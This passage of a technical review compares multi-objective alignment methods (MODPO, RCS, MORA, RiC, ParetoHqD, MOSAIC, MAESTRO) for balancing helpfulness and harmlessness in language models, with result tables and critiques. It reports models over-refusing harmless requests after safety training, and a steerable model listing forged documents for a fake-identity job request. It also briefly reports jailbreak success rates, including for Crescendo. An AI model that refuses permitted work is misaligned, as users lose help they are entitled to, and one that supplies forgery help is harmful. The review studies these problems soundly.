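$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w}\big[\,m - (1-w)\,\Delta r_{\text{harm}}\big]\Big)$$

With w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. Otherwise the harmlessness gap acts as a margin, so if the preferred response is also more harmless, the policy has to favour it by more before the loss gets small.

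Suppose the helpfulness label favours the lock-opening instructions, the harmlessness model scores the refusal two points higher, and the weights are equal. The expression inside σ is then 2m + 2. At the start of training m is zero, so the strength of the pair's update is 1 − σ(2), or about 0.12. If the harmlessness model had instead scored the instructions two points higher, the strength would have been 0.88, about seven times as much.

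If annotators choose the instructions 88% of the time, which corresponds to a helpfulness gap of two, the average loss is lowest at m = 0. The model then favours neither response, as it should when two equally weighted objectives disagree by equal amounts. With only one label per pair, though, the loss always pushes the model towards the instructions, only less strongly.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on BeaverTails, using reward models in place of annotators. MODPO produced a better Pareto front than DPO soups or a weighted sum of DPO losses, and its front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is an easy strategy to discover.

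### What the lemma proves

Xu and colleagues compare the gradient for one objective, G₁, with the change ΔG₂ that a second objective makes to it. They state in a lemma that the two do not oppose each other (G₁ · ΔG₂ ≥ 0) if and only if the preference pair is reward-consistent.

In the proof, the MODPO gradient for any pair is a number multiplied by a fixed vector that raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The second objective changes only the number, making it larger when the preferred response also wins on that objective, so ΔG₂ points the same way as G₁, and smaller when it loses, so ΔG₂ points the opposite way. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already made the same observation in *Sequential Preference Optimization* about their method, SPO, which trains on one objective after another and takes the margin from the previous round's model.

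This result is correct, but it does not extend to three objectives. Xu and colleagues state that the update still grows only for consistent pairs in that case, which is wrong because the margin is then a weighted sum of the gaps on the other two objectives. If the preferred response wins by three points on truthfulness and loses by one on harmlessness, equal weights still give a larger update, although the pair is inconsistent.

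The lemma also concerns MODPO and SPO, while most of the RCS experiments use plain DPO, which has no margin. The argument for DPO is simpler, because a consistent pair has the same label on both objectives and a single update serves both. But the objectives can still conflict on such a pair when labels are noisy. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* gives the DPO gradient, averaged over noisy labels, as (q − p) times a vector that all objectives share, where q is the policy's current preference for a response and p is the probability that annotators prefer it on the given objective. Suppose annotators prefer answer A 90% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. Both objectives raise q for A until it reaches 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.9, helpfulness still raises q but harmlessness lowers it.

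### Filtering an existing dataset

To test the principle, Xu and colleagues first trained a Llama 3 model for harmlessness with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They then trained three copies of it on helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of scored responses. (An appendix names HelpSteer2 instead, but the results match the later UltraFeedback ones.) They used all the pairs for one copy, only the consistent pairs for another, and only the inconsistent pairs for the third. The harmlessness scores came from the harmlessness-trained model's implicit DPO reward.

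The harmless rate comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B as judge. The helpfulness win rate comes from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4o compares each model's responses with those of the SFT model they were all trained from.

| Further training on | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (harmlessness-trained model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
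| All helpfulness pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on consistent pairs preserved harmlessness completely but recovered only a fifth of the helpfulness gain. The model's helpfulness win rate against the SFT model was 43.4%, so it had not regained the helpfulness it lost in safety training.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the consistent subset may have been too small, but this is hard to reconcile with the result for the inconsistent subset, which was also smaller than the full dataset and gave the highest win rate. Unless the two subsets differed greatly in size, the helpfulness gain must have come largely from the conflicting pairs. A likely reason is the way the pairs were scored. The implied reward measures how much safety training raised a response's probability, and on an everyday question that probably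 reflects caution more than actual safety. The filter would then remove the pairs that teach an over-cautious model to answer properly.

### Building new consistent pairs

RCS replaces the lost pairs by sampling new responses. For each prompt, it adds eight responses from the SFT model to the two in the dataset, and reward models score all ten on every objective. RCS then compares the 45 possible pairs, discards those on which the objectives disagree, and keeps the remaining pair with the widest score gap on the objective currently being trained. If the developer trains all objectives together, RCS keeps the pair with the widest gap in the weighted sum of scores.

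In one example, the prompt asks whether people should be allowed to marry their siblings, and three of the sampled responses have these scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| No, with the genetic and legal reasons | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A short history, then advice against it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A bare "not advisable" | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The first and third responses differ most in helpfulness, but RCS discards that pair because the third is the most harmless. It keeps the pair in which the first response is preferred to the second.

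Consistent pairs are easy to find with two objectives. A prompt has none only if the ranking by helpfulness is the exact reverse of the ranking by harmlessness, which has a one in 3.6 million chance of happening for ten responses with unrelated scores. In the 2025 experiments, every prompt yielded a pair with two objectives, and all but 30 did with three. However, the preferred response need not be good, because it only has to score higher than the other response on each objective. In a test with a 3B model, adding a minimum score or a minimum gap changed the results by less than two points in either direction.

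### Results with DPO, MODPO and SPO

Xu and colleagues compared RCS with three other ways of preparing the helpfulness data. "Original" uses the dataset unchanged, and "mixed" adds the harmlessness data to it. RSDPO-W samples responses as RCS does, but pairs the responses with the highest and lowest average reward, whether or not the objectives agree. DPO and SPO started from the harmlessness-trained model, which scored 90.4% on harmlessness and had a 35.9% win rate.

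| Loss | Data | UltraFeedback: harmless | UltraFeedback: wins | HelpSteer2: harmless | HelpSteer2: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Original | 56.5 | **72.3** | 71.2 | 60.2 |
| DPO | Mixed | 76.5 | 63.7 | 83.3 | 52.1 |
| DPO | RSDPO-W | 74.6 | 66.9 | 80.8 | 55.4 |
| DPO | RCS | **84.4** | 71.1 | **84.2** | **62.9** |
| MODPO | Original | 42.5 | 79.0 | 48.5 | 68.0 |
| MODPO | Mixed | **69.4** | 75.0 | **66.2** | 58.0 |
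| MODPO | RSDPO-W | 46.2 | 77.9 | 56.3 | 66.1 |
| MODPO | RCS | 65.0 | **81.4** | 62.5 | **74.4** |
| SPO | Original | 62.7 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| SPO | Mixed | 80.4 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 52.5 |
| SPO | RSDPO-W | 77.5 | 63.4 | 82.2 | 58.3 |
| SPO | RCS | **88.1** | **69.2** | **84.2** | **63.5** |

RCS comes first in nine of the twelve comparisons. It loses one on helpfulness, with DPO on UltraFeedback, where the original data gives 1.2 points more helpfulness but 28 points less harmlessness. It loses the other two on harmlessness with MODPO, where the mixed data leads by 4.4 and 3.7 points. The published table omits the MODPO rows.

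MODPO's harmless rates were low because it started from the SFT model, which is only 46.7% harmless, and put 0.9 of the weight on helpfulness. These weights scale the harmlessness margin by 0.1/0.9, or a ninth, so training is close to DPO on helpfulness alone. On UltraFeedback, MODPO with the original data reached 42.5% and 79.0%, against 38.5% and 77.2% for helpfulness-only DPO.

An ablation on HelpSteer2 separates the two steps of the selection. Choosing the pair with the widest helpfulness gap, without the consistency test, gave 70.0% harmless responses and 69.6% wins. Choosing a consistent pair at random gave 86.7% and 55.0%. Full RCS, which combines both steps, gave 84.2% and 62.9%. Adding the consistency test is therefore a good trade-off, since it raises harmlessness by 14 points and lowers helpfulness by nearly 7.

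When Xu and colleagues trained on both objectives together, using a mixture of SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback prompts, RCS produced 96.3% harmless responses and a 77.0% win rate, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% for the original data. The average of the two measures rose by 23 points, which is the improvement reported in the abstract. RSDPO-W, which lacks only the consistency test, reached 94.0% and 70.1%, so sampling fresh responses and scoring them on both objectives accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. The consistency test accounts for the rest, mostly by increasing helpfulness.

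The MODPO baseline in that comparison scores 69.4% and 75.0%. These scores match the 2025 result for mixed data with a helpfulness weight of 0.9 to two decimals, although the appendix on baselines describes equal weights. If they come from the same run, the baseline's poor harmlessness is due to the weighting rather than the method.

RCS's win rate falls as objectives are added to the test, from 77.0% with two to 74.9% with truthfulness added and 64.8% with conciseness added as well, but it still beats the baselines at each step. The strict test becomes impractical with many more objectives. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with RCS, applied it to 15 objectives and 20,000 prompts and ended up with fewer than 2,000 pairs. That is still more than chance would produce, since only one pair in 16,384 would agree on all 15 objectives if they were unrelated.

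### Letting some conflicts back in

Developers can relax the test in two ways. The first is to drop an objective. When Xu and colleagues trained for truthfulness after harmlessness and helpfulness, strict RCS gave a harmless rate of 62.1% and a win rate of 76.1%. Requiring agreement only on truthfulness and harmlessness raised the harmless rate to 72.3% and lowered the win rate to 72.9%. Requiring it only on truthfulness and helpfulness gave a harmless rate of 55.2% and a win rate of 77.9%. Truthfulness hardly changed. Developers can therefore roughly control the trade-off by choosing which objectives to protect.

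The second way, new in the published version, mixes in some original pairs that are only slightly inconsistent, with a reward gap between −1 and 0:

| Share of inconsistent pairs | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| 10% | 82.1% | 73.0% |
| 20% | 75.0% | 74.3% |

The first tenth costs 2.3 points of harmlessness for 1.9 of helpfulness. The second costs 7.1 for 1.2, which few developers would accept.

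*VC-Soup* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a score, the cosine between a pair's list of reward gaps and a list of ones. Gaps of 3 and 1 give 0.89, 3 and −1 give 0.45, and 3 and −3 give zero. A developer can choose any cut-off, but the scores depend on the scales of the reward models.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) raises a more basic objection to filtering out conflicts. It argues that a dataset of agreeing pairs omits every real trade-off, and so cannot reveal the Pareto front. The effect of the weights in RCS is consistent with this. Moving the harmlessness weight from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the harmless rate only from 93.8% to 97.5% and lowered the win rate from 78.8% to 71.1%. These results cover a good but small region of the front. That may not matter to a developer who wants one balanced model, but it should matter to one who wants to offer users a choice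 of trade-offs.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* also warns against excluding every conflicting pair, because this can discard informative labels and make the model worse. This need not contradict the RCS results, because the paper's method labels pairs separately for each objective and combines the gradients with a rule designed for conflicts. In sequential DPO, a conflicting pair has only its helpfulness label, and the loss has no term to preserve harmlessness.

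### More samples from the same prompts

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sampling more than eight responses per prompt would help further. They tried 16, 32 and 64, using prompts from SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 and the same Llama 3 starting model. For each prompt, they used the safe response with the highest reward-model score as the preferred response and the unsafe one with the lowest score as the rejected response. If every response was safe, they used the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response.

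| Samples per prompt | In sequence: harmless | In sequence: wins | Together: harmless | Together: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.8% | 39.6% | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| 32 | 97.9% | 34.4% | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| 64 | 97.5% | 46.4% | 99.4% | 54.3% |

With both objectives trained together, helpfulness stayed within 1.5 points. With sequential training, the win rate dipped and then rose to its highest value at 64 samples. It did not level off, though the variation could be noise between runs.

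The sampled responses showed a similar pattern when a language model scored their helpfulness from 1 to 5. On safety prompts, over 30% of responses received a 1, and quadrupling the number of samples did not noticeably change the distribution of scores. Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompt limits the rewards a response can reach, no matter how many responses are sampled.

### Rewriting the prompts: MORA

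Their remedy, Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation (MORA), changes the prompts. It first finds safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness score is below 3.5. Another language model then combines each of them with a random harmless request into a single message, in four variations. One example combines a request to get a neighbour's legally parked car towed with a question about cognitive behavioural therapy. In one variation, the user complains about the parking, admits that the model probably won't help with that, and asks about the therapy instead.

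The model in training then writes eight responses to each variation. Llama-Guard-3-8B marks them as safe or unsafe, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model scores their quality. MORA discards any variation whose responses are all safe or all unsafe. For each remaining variation v it computes the margin

$$M(v) = \max_{y\ \text{safe}} r(v,y) \;-\; \min_{y\ \text{unsafe}} r(v,y)$$

and keeps the variation with the largest one. If the safe responses score 2 and 5 and the unsafe ones 1 and −3, the margin is 8. The best safe response and the worst unsafe response become the DPO pair. Whenever the margin is positive, the preferred response is both safer and better, so MORA also trains on reward-consistent pairs, with safety as a pass-or-fail objective. In the main experiments, 5,856 such pairs replaced the ordinary safety data.

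Huang and colleagues leave RCS out of their comparisons, but both groups used the same starting model and benchmarks, so their figures are comparable. The third number, if given, is the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Training | RCS: harmless / wins / truthful | MORA: harmless / wins / truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness (UltraFeedback) | 84.4 / 71.1 | 99.3 / 73.2 |
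| Helpfulness, then harmlessness (UltraFeedback) | 85.4 / 72.4 | 99.8 / 64.4 |
| Both together | 96.3 / 77.0 | 96.5 / 79.1 |
| Three in sequence (UltraFeedback) | 86.3 / 75.5 / 67.0 | 99.7 / 76.6 / 72.5 |
| Three in sequence (HelpSteer2) | 85.6 / 74.0 / 66.3 | 99.9 / 72.5 / 71.0 |

MORA's clearest advantage in sequential training is in harmlessness, followed by truthfulness, where it leads by about five points. The two are close on helpfulness, except that MORA falls 8 points behind when safety training comes last. Huang and colleagues call their method robust to the order of training, which somewhat overstates the result given a 9-point drop in the win rate.

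The harmlessness figures should also be discounted because Llama-Guard-3-8B both selects the safe responses for training and grades the finished model. The run with 16 samples and no rewriting scored 99.8% on this classifier, so a near-perfect harmlessness score doesn't require fused prompts.

Some published comparisons contain errors. MODPO's UltraFeedback scores in the three-objective table match, to two decimals, the scores Xu and colleagues reported for RSDPO-W. MORA's average for joint training is listed as 86.67, which is the RCS average. The mean of MORA's two scores is 87.8.

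Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the fused prompts when they varied the amount of MORA data. They started from a helpfulness-trained model and trained it on 10,000 ordinary safety pairs plus up to 5,000 MORA pairs. As they added MORA pairs, the win rate rose steadily to about 73% while the harmless rate stayed above 97%. A control with 5,000 extra pairs from unfused prompts, chosen by the same classifier and reward model, would show how much of the gain is due to the fusion.

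### Does the prompt set the ceiling?

A good response may exist even if none appears in 64 samples. If the model gives such a response a probability of one in 10,000, then 64 samples contain one only 0.6% of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution, going from 16 samples to 64 also raises the average best score only from about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean to about 2.3.

Training can move a model much further than picking the best of several samples does. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance with the KL divergence. For the best of n samples, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Their MODPO models trained with a strong KL penalty had moved about as far as the best of 64. Matching the models trained with a weak penalty would have required an impractically large n.

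The ceiling also depends on which model generates the responses. In the RCS experiments, a 3B Llama model trained on pairs built from its own responses reached a harmless rate of 80.8% and a win rate of 62.0%. With responses from a larger Llama model, it reached 90.4% and 65.1%, so the prompts alone did not set the limit. SIPO's review and rewriting steps are another way to get responses that plain sampling misses.

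The scoring rule also creates part of the ceiling. Huang and colleagues instructed their helpfulness judge to ignore safety entirely and not to penalize illegal or dangerous responses. Under that rule, the most helpful answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is accurate instructions. No safe answer can score as high, so the two objectives conflict by definition on such prompts, regardless of the model or the number of samples.

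A weaker form of the claim holds up. When Xu and colleagues trained RCS on SafeRLHF prompts alone, the win rate was 62.4%, compared with 77.0% when the mixture included UltraFeedback prompts. They too attributed the gap to the limited scope of safety prompts. A model that sees mostly harmful requests gets much more practice at refusing than at answering. Fused prompts, which combine a harmful request with a harmless one, give it practice at both in one response. A Llama 3 model trained with MORA balanced the equation for burning methane but declined to explain how to make a bomb when a prompt asked for both. A Mistral model trained with MORA refused when asked only about the bomb and offered to help with something else, so the ceiling on helpfulness for a purely harmful prompt is unchanged.

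## Fine-tuning on the best trade-offs: Rewards-in-Context and ParetoHqD

RCS and MORA each produce a model with one fixed balance between the objectives, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train again. A steerable model lets the user set the balance after training. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built one with SFT alone in *Rewards-in-Context*.

### Writing the scores into the prompt

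Rewards-in-Context (RiC) starts from an ordinary dataset of prompts and responses. Reward models score every response on each objective, and RiC rescales the scores so that each objective has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then adds them to the prompt, rounded to one decimal place. A training line for the locked-car question might read:

> I've locked my keys in my car. How can I open the door? Harmlessness: 1.6. Helpfulness: −0.4. → I can't give instructions for that, but a breakdown service can open it without damage.

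The model learns to produce the text after the arrow from the text before it. Poor responses do no harm here, because they are paired with poor scores and teach the model what those scores mean. RiC can therefore train on the whole dataset, and the user later asks for high scores.

Responses that score highly on both objectives are rare in the data, so a second stage generates more of them. The model receives random training prompts with the maximum target on every objective except one, which gets a random target. It writes 20,000 responses, and RiC discards those at or below the 70th percentile on every objective, so a response with a very high score on one objective and a very low score on the other is kept. RiC labels the remaining responses with their actual scores rather than the requested targets, and fine-tunes on them together with some of the original data. In an ablation, most of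 the gain from this stage came from the new responses, and the filter added only a little.

### From weights to target scores

The weights users choose must be converted into target scores for the model. The obvious method places each objective's target between its lowest and highest score, in proportion to the objective's weight. If scores run from −4 to 4, equal weights give a target of zero on both objectives, which amounts to requesting an average answer.

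RiC instead sets the target to the maximum for any objective whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of objectives, and lowers it only for objectives with smaller weights. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the targets are 4 and 0.8. With equal weights, both are 4, a combination that hardly any real response achieves. This conversion gave a better Pareto front than the proportional one. A smoother version, which sets both targets to about 1.7 at equal weights, did about as well, so raising targets near the top of the scale probably has little effect on the model.

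The *ParetoHqD* preprint argues that RiC cannot express the different trade-offs because it fixes the larger weight's target at the maximum. This is wrong for two objectives, since the other target still changes with the weights. The objection is partly right for three objectives, because weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give exactly the same targets as 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25.

### How well RiC worked

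Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, and on summaries of Reddit posts. RiC's front lay outside the fronts of both PPO on the weighted reward and rewarded soups, the PPO counterpart of DPO soups. On summaries, some of this advantage came from starting with the base model, while both PPO methods started with the SFT model. The base model was already faithful to the posts, and ordinary SFT made it less so.

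RiC did less well in a later comparison, *Which Preferences to Train On?*, where its hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails was 6.6, against 8.8 for rewarded soups. Its front also collapsed when reward models not used in training scored the same responses. This suggests that RiC had learned the peculiarities of its reward models more than the qualities they were meant to measure.

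One example prompt is a question about how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed the forged documents to obtain. With equal weights, it gave ordinary advice about job applications, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it replied that it didn't understand the question. The first answer shows a risk of giving users this control, since anyone who wants forged documents can lower the weight on harmlessness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend additional checks and filters.

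### Choosing data along a direction: ParetoHqD

RiC trains one model on all the data, whereas ParetoHqD trains a separate model for each weighting of the objectives, using 100 carefully chosen examples. The premise of ParetoHqD is that a model learns nearly all its abilities in pretraining, so a small set of good examples can teach it which kind of response to give.

For each objective, ParetoHqD first computes a point between the lowest and highest scores in the dataset:

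$$W_k = r_k^{\min} + w_k\,\big(r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}\big)$$

This is the proportional target that RiC rejected, but ParetoHqD uses it only to set a direction. It draws a ray through W from the ideal corner, where every objective has its maximum score. Along this ray, the objectives' shortfalls from their maximum scores stay in a fixed ratio.

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 10 and the user puts 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. Then W is (7, 3), and the ray from (10, 10) gives up three points of helpfulness for every seven of harmlessness. If a response falls short of the maximum by a on helpfulness and b on harmlessness, its distance from the ray is |0.7a − 0.3b| / √(0.7² + 0.3²). Take four candidates:

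| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Distance from ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9.5 | 1.0 | 6.95 | 3.09 |
| Q | 8.0 | 4.5 | 6.95 | 0.33 |
| R | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.95 | 2.43 |
| S | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.80 | 0.00 |

S lies exactly on the ray, but Q scores higher than S on both objectives, so S is not on the front and is excluded. Of the other three, Q is closest to the ray and becomes the training example. A weighted sum cannot distinguish between P, Q and R, although they are very different answers. Q also has the lowest Tchebycheff score, which means its largest weighted shortfall is smaller than that of any other answer. With two objectives on the same scale, the ray meets the front at the point where the Tchebycheff score is lowest.

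A real dataset has too few responses on the first front, so ParetoHqD adds the front of the remaining responses and repeats this until it has enough examples. With 11 weightings and 100 examples each, it stops once it has at least 550 examples rather than 1,100, because neighbouring weightings can share data. One drawback is that if the example above had needed the second front, S would return and rank ahead of Q, because the final choice depends only on distance from the ray.

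Selecting the Pareto front also involves comparing scores across prompts, although preference training determines only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Some responses may therefore reach the front because their prompts were easy. RiC's labels have the same weakness.

In the first training stage, each model is fine-tuned on its 100 examples for 200 steps with a batch size of eight, so it goes through every example 16 times and may overfit. To provide new data for the second stage, the three first-stage models closest to full helpfulness, full harmlessness and equal weights each answer 10,000 prompts. ParetoHqD finds the best Pareto fronts among each model's responses. For each weighting, it then selects the 50 responses nearest that weighting's ray from the most suitable of the three sets, and trains the weighting's model on them. The second stage improved the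 front further.

### What ParetoHqD gained

On HH-RLHF, ParetoHqD had the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness, with RiC second and MODPO third. ParetoHqD also had the best front for summary quality and faithfulness on Reddit posts, where the baselines covered only a narrow range of trade-offs. It did well when humour was added as a third objective for the assistant. The table gives the results for harmlessness and helpfulness. A response counts as collapsed if it repeats a short phrase more than three times or has fewer than five words.

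| Method | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the weighted reward | 0.378 | 35.4% |
| Rewarded soups | 0.361 | 31.3% |
| MOD | 0.355 | 49.7% |
| MODPO | 0.507 | 14.0% |
| RiC | 0.633 | 41.9% |
| ParetoHqD | 0.753 | 7.0% |

PPO and MODPO had only five weightings, while the other methods had eleven. This puts PPO and MODPO at a disadvantage, because extra points can increase the hypervolume but never reduce it. The comparison between ParetoHqD and RiC is fairer because both had eleven, and ParetoHqD needed less than half of RiC's computing time.

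*ParetoHqD* attributes the collapsed responses to weighted sums, which it says mix examples with conflicting patterns, but its ablation doesn't support this. The collapse rate was 6.7% with a small training set chosen by weighted sum, and 6.1% after the first stage with one chosen by direction. Fine-tuning on the full dataset, where the weights don't affect which examples are used, gave 35.7%. The improvement therefore comes from using a small set of high-scoring examples.

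Selecting examples by direction does widen the range of trade-offs. On a subset of HH-RLHF whose Pareto front has a dent, this method picked up examples from the dent, while selecting by weighted sum picked up none. Even on the original data, selecting by weighted sum produced similar examples for different weightings, and the resulting models behaved alike.

All these results come from Llama-2-7B, a base model from 2023, with answers of at most 128 tokens. The main reward models are also small, and the same ones were used to select the training data and score the results, so ParetoHqD may share RiC's weakness under new reward models. Current models have already been extensively aligned, and 100 examples might change them much less or do more damage. The method also produces a separate fine-tuned model for each weighting, and the computation it needs grows with the number of objectives.

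### Letting failures set the mixture: MOSAIC

Developers often have separate datasets for separate objectives and must decide how much of each to use. *MOSAIC* (Dou and Yang, 2026) uses the failures from one training round to determine the data for the next. Its three objectives are resisting harmful requests spread over several turns, answering harmless requests that look risky, and following instructions that a program can check.

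After each round, yes-or-no checks record failures, such as leaking code or refusing a request that could have been answered safely. MOSAIC combines the checks into a score from 1 to 5 and groups the failures by type of prompt. An automated agent uses these results to choose each dataset's share, the weights of the prompt types within it, and the failures to focus on. Every round has a budget of one million tokens and starts again from the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

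| Round | Data shares: attacks / risky-looking / instructions | Attack resistance | Avoiding over-refusal | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 2.76 | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 3.23 | 3.64 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 40 / 40 / 20 | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 35 / 45 / 20 | 4.46 | 4.33 | 3.70 |
| 4 | 35 / 45 / 20 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 3.58 |
| 5 | 35 / 45 / 20 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.65 |

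The first round put half the data into attacks and made the model refuse far too much. The last three rounds all mixed the datasets in the same proportions, but attack resistance still varied by 0.7 points. Dou and Yang attribute this to the choice of examples within each dataset. Round 4 concentrated most heavily on the over-refusal failures and did worse, while round 5 brought back some simple attacks and cut the most extreme risky-looking prompts. Their explanation is plausible, but each round was run only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

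Dou and Yang then used separate tests to compare the round 5 model with the starting model and with a model trained on a random million-token mixture. The first two rows below are averages over three attack methods and four sets of harmless prompts.

| Measure | Starting model | Random mixture | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 72.7% | 13.2% | 34.7% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 6.7% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
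| Instruction following (IFEval) | 74.7% | 47.3% | 78.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.7% | 78.5% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.5% | 69.2% | 69.3% |

MOSAIC halved the attack success rate with almost no loss elsewhere, a good result for so little data. The model is still far from safe, because Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, succeeded 63% of the time. The random-mixture model resisted attacks much better, so neither model dominates the other.

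The random mixture is also a weak baseline. Attack conversations make up 79% of the examples in the combined pool, so if the mixture was drawn evenly from it, heavy over-refusal would be expected. A better test of the agent would fix the dataset shares at 35%, 45% and 20% and choose the examples within each dataset at random.

### Which objectives need a control

RiC produced no clear Pareto front when its two rewards were positively correlated, because the model responded to only one of them. Yang and colleagues treat this as a fault to fix, but users may not need to choose between two objectives that rise together. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether a developer can identify such pairs before training.

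They used two measurements to predict whether one model can improve both objectives. The first is the conflict rate of the preference pairs. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores when a reward model rates the SFT model's answers to a set of prompts. A low conflict rate and a high correlation predict that one model can improve both. The opposite pattern predicts a trade-off, so it makes sense to provide a control for it.

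Tsoi and Dönmez then trained MODPO models at five or six weights for each pair, always with helpfulness as the first objective, and compared them with the SFT model on 400 prompts. People labelled the HelpSteer data, and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback.

| Dataset and second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | All five |
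| HelpSteer: coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | All five |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | Two of five |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | 22.6% | −0.16 | One of six |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 | None |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 16.4% | 0.88 | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 | None |

The predictions worked on HelpSteer, but the easiest cases tested them little, because correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.98 and are nearly the same score. For longer answers, the conflict rate is fairly low, but the correlation is slightly negative and both objectives improved at only one weight, so a developer relying on the conflict rate alone would have been misled.

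On UltraFeedback the predictions failed completely. The trained models' responses had grown to averages of up to about 970 words, and nearly all of them repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the responses again with a penalty on repetition, the scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. For honesty and instruction following, the averages on both objectives were then above the SFT model's at every weight, as predicted. Truthfulness still fell, and it had the highest conflict rate and lowest correlation of the three. The measurements therefore seem to predict results better than the first scores suggest, but this conclusion depends on one training run per model and on a reward model that may give repetitive text lower scores.

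For pairs that do need a control, the developer must decide how many models to train. Tsoi and Dönmez trained six MODPO models for helpfulness and harmlessness, at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They then tested two ways to approximate models trained directly at the weights in between. The nearest existing model's scores differed from the directly trained model's by an average of 1.06 for helpfulness and 2.32 for harm. Averaging the parameters of the two neighbouring models gave differences of 1.11 for helpfulness and 1.18 for harm. Averaging therefore comes fairly close, since helpfulness ranged over about 11 points and harm over about 16 across the six models. Some of the remaining gap is probably noise in the directly trained models. For example, the one trained at 0.7 was less helpful than the existing models at both 0.6 and 0.8.

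### Which weightings to train on

A developer who trains a single steerable model doesn't have to store a family of models, but must still choose how often each weighting appears in training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* shows that no fixed distribution of weightings suits every pair of objectives. Its method uses PPO instead of SFT and puts the weights into the prompt as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

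Of three fixed schedules, one that concentrated on balanced weightings worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. For the humour pair, a schedule that favoured the extremes recovered much of the Pareto front. The paper's method, MAESTRO, changes the schedule during training by regularly checking which weightings give the lowest weighted scores and using them more often. It matched or beat all three fixed schedules on both pairs, by a much larger margin on the humour pair.

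On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 10.6, compared with 9.5 for the best baseline, a variant of rewarded soups. MAESTRO's lowest weighted score across weightings was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for that baseline. On summaries, its hypervolume matched the baseline's, and its lowest weighted score was slightly worse. MAESTRO still led on harmlessness and helpfulness under the new reward models that made RiC collapse.

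However, a weighting can have a low weighted score even when the model can't improve on it. If full instructions score (10, 0) and a refusal scores (0, 10), a perfect model scores 10 at either extreme but only 5 at equal weights. MAESTRO would keep adding balanced weightings anyway. Measuring each weighting's shortfall from its best attainable score would avoid this, but the developer would first have to estimate that best score for every weighting.

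## Adjusting the update when helpfulness and safety conflict: Safe RLHF, GAPO and RACO

SIPO, RCS, MORA and ParetoHqD deal with conflicts by changing the training data. A developer can instead keep the data and change how each training update combines the objectives. This requires a separate signal for each objective, so developers who use reinforcement learning often train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

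### Two reward models or one

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2 in 2023 and chose between their scores with a simple rule. The reward for a response y to a prompt x was

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

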